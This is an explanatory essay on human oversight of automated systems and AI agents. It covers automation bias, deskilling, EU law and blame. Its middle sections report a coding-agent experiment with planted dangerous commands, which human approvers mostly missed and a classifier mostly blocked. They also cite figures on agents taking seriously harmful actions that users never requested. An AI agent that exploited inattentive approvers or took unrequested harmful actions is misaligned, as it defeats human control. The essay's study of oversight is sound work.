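Methods for combining judgements use what a person knows but leave the final weighing to a formula. In many other systems, the machine does all the work and the person can only approve or reject the result. If software redirects 30 aircraft and gives the controller one minute to approve the plan, the controller has two seconds per route. A controller who has heard about the fuel truck can still reject the plan if the screen shows how many aircraft will land at each airport, but can't check 30 routes for conflicts. After a veto, somebody also has to produce another plan, which the controller may not have done by hand for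 years. A veto is worth little without time, information and practice. The Patriot operators, who had 15 seconds to object, had too little time and information.

### The ironies of automation

The classic argument that automation takes these things away comes from a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

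1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, and unused skills fade. An operator who once ran a plant smoothly may overcorrect like a beginner after years of watching it.
3. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to form one.
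4. Nobody can keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
5. The machine is there because it decides better than the operator. The operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, only whether they look acceptable.
6. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

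Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so they may need the most training.

The premises hold better in some settings than in others. The fourth comes from experiments with rare signals, so it applies less well to a controller who approves a new plan every few minutes. The fifth is true of the software's calculations, but a controller can still check a plan against private information such as the shortage of fuel trucks. The second depends on how much the operator still does by hand, and its effects may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had learned the work before automation.

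She also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the whole discipline, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, even though the engineers' own procedures and designs would fail without it.

### Missing an error and following one

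Automation bias can mean missing a problem that the machine didn't report or following a wrong recommendation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. Some students had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge leaving its safe range, and told them what to do. All the students could see the gauges, which were always right.

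When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without it responded 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Both groups had the same gauges, so the students with the aid missed events because they had stopped looking, not because they lacked information.

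An operator can also see the relevant information and still not understand it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work and then failed. People who had only monitored the full automation took longer to resume making decisions than those who had worked manually. They had noticed about as many facts as the manual group but understood less of what the facts meant. Similarly, an approval screen can list every route while the controller still can't say which airport is about to fill up.

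### The planted command

The largest recent test of human approval involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that blocks actions it classifies as too risky.

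| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so the human veto would have added about half a percentage point. The testers were least useful where the classifier needed correcting, rejecting only 5 per cent of the commands it missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked.

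Testers also became less attentive, rejecting about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether it timed the swap at random, so differences between people with short and long sessions may explain some of this decline.

The experiment supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

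Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

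### How users of agents moved onto the loop

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless, and users may reject a good plan simply because they prefer another. Still, the contrast suggests that people exercise judgement when deciding what to do, and much less when approving one technical step among hundreds.

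Many users had already reduced their role. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have differed from the start,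 so the figures don't prove that experience caused the change.

Interruptions are better evidence of a decision than approvals, because the person has to notice something and act. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), which is usually how a machine gets information that only the person has. But 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow or doing too much, and none of the figures measure how many errors went unnoticed.

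Interrupting an agent also helps only if there is time to do it. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes repairing the wrong file, but not one that deletes a database in a second. In a broader sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to an agent that asks permission 100 times a day, about one request a day would be for an irreversible action, and the user would have time to examine it properly.

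People who are careful in one part of their work may not be careful in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing code and reviewing actions protect against different harms, since a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others did. Perhaps heavy users hear of more incidents and also grow more used to approving, but the result doesn't support the idea that awareness of a risk makes people careful.

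Most of these developers said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61 per cent may not hold for developers in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that learns from a tired user's clicks would infer that the user wants fewer questions.

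In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The agent now acts unless the classifier blocks it or the user interrupts, which moves the user from in the loop to on the loop. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but judging by its own numbers, this will work only if they review much more carefully than the testers did.

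### Remedies and what they cost

Making people commit to an answer first keeps them thinking, but they then have to do the work twice and may ignore most of the machine's corrections, as the radiologists who diagnosed first did. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs with 199 online participants. One made people answer first, one made them wait for the advice, and one showed the advice only on request. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and mainly people who enjoy demanding thought benefited. With a coding agent, committing first would mean writing each command before seeing the agent's version, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

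Holding people accountable can also help. In another experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation errors than students who didn't. But accountability helps only if the operator has time to check, and a controller with two seconds per route doesn't.

Bainbridge proposed changing the machine as well. It should fail obviously, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a leak can hide the leak until nobody can contain it. If people must check its decisions in detail, it should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when a less transparent method would be more efficient. She suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period each shift, or by using a simulator where that is impossible. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has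 thought of, so the training has to cover general strategies.

Planting more errors would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting a machine that was deliberately made to fail. The swapped permission requests could be a milder version, because the dangerous command never ran. An employer could use such requests as drills and tell people afterwards, though the experiment didn't test whether this makes them more careful.

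Asking fewer, larger questions may work better. Users who barely look at commands do reject plans, and operators in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment had better situation awareness when they could combine the planner's priorities. Another option is a standing rule, such as "never send data outside the company". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving repeatedly and accepting an automated review they can't inspect. Standing rules avoid both, but a permission given last month may not suit today's task.

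### Do operators lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that operators lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software for marking possible growths on the screen in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, chosen at random. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

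| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. One explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the coloured boxes searched less actively on days without them. An earlier experiment by other researchers found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on.

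But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and much else changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have found less, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the only change had been that doctors searched worse without AI, the detection rate with AI should have been at least as high as the old unaided rate. It was lower (third row of the table), which gives some support to these other explanations, though the difference could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, which can happen when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

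Outside experts were also cautious. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the result, in comments to the UK's Science Media Centre that were republished in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about the paper, described their work as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

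Two other studies found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without it held steady. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway over 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

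| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline.

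The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline might be a temporary lapse of attention rather than a lost skill. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have lost nothing because they had never relied on the software, which didn't improve their results even when it was on. The three-year study fits the first explanation less well, since its doctors kept access to AI throughout.

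A lost skill matters only if somebody will need it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation": doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In colonoscopy, that practice could mean that some patients miss an early diagnosis if the AI really helps, whereas a controller could practise on recorded traffic without putting anyone at risk.

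### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

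- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

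The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an operator on the loop can satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and the staff might still approve nearly everything. The warning alone is unlikely to change much, judging by the developers who knew of incidents and still approved without looking.

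EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a loan refusal isn't necessarily a human decision just because a bank employee signs it.

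### Can oversight duties protect bad systems?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they don't help because people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. People follow wrong advice, override good advice and often can't tell which is which. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can answer every objection by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of its choice of algorithm.

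Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using it for that decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it.

The evidence for his first step is strong on average, but one in ten of the bail judges did better than the risk score, and a court with good records could find out which ones. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), list what an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. The testers who approved dangerous commands had the power to stop them but probably weren't paying enough attention. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shares the doubts about overseers' competence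 and motives, and proposes rules for oversight bodies that assume they may fail, such as collective decisions and review by others. Laux and Sterz's group both accept that having an official approve decisions is not enough, but they would fix the duty of oversight rather than abandon it.

The second step is harder to test. It assumes that agencies would face more resistance if they couldn't promise human oversight. That may be true of a controversial tool for sentencing or policing. For a routine tool, an agency that didn't have to provide oversight might automate the decision and leave nobody to hear complaints. Requiring evidence beforehand, as Green demands, would be useful in either case, and a planted-error test like Anthropic's shows that collecting some is practical.

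### Who takes the blame?

Some people would keep a human decider even if doing so lowers accuracy, because a person affected by a decision should be able to get reasons from someone who had the authority to decide otherwise. Gonzalez and colleagues' claim that an AI system can't bear responsibility supports this view. A human decider can also admit that the rule was wrong for a particular case, an error that measuring accuracy against that rule would not reveal.

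In the fact-checking calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, letting people decide every case lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points compared with the best division of cases. If a benefits office lost as much accuracy, it would make 37 more wrong decisions per 1,000, and those 37 applicants also have a claim to fair treatment. An appeal to a person who has time to study the case might provide the reasons with a smaller loss of accuracy than hurried approval of every case. This would work only if applicants knew they could appeal and had the means to do so.

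Holding the operator responsible is also unfair if they had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish called an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

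A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why blame can be hard to divide. A self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving. They criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

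The driver chose to look at a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor a car that rarely needed help, the kind of job Fitts and colleagues warned about in 1951. If responsibility should follow control, Uber should bear a large share of it for choosing this arrangement, regardless of who the driver was.

The same principle applies to the controller with one minute to approve 30 routes. An investigator could distinguish a careless approval from one that nobody could have refused if there were a record of how long the controller had, what the screen showed and whether a workable alternative existed. Employers would also have to treat mistaken approvals and mistaken vetoes alike. If a controller has to explain every veto that causes delay but never an approval that does, approving is safer for the controller even when the plan looks wrong.
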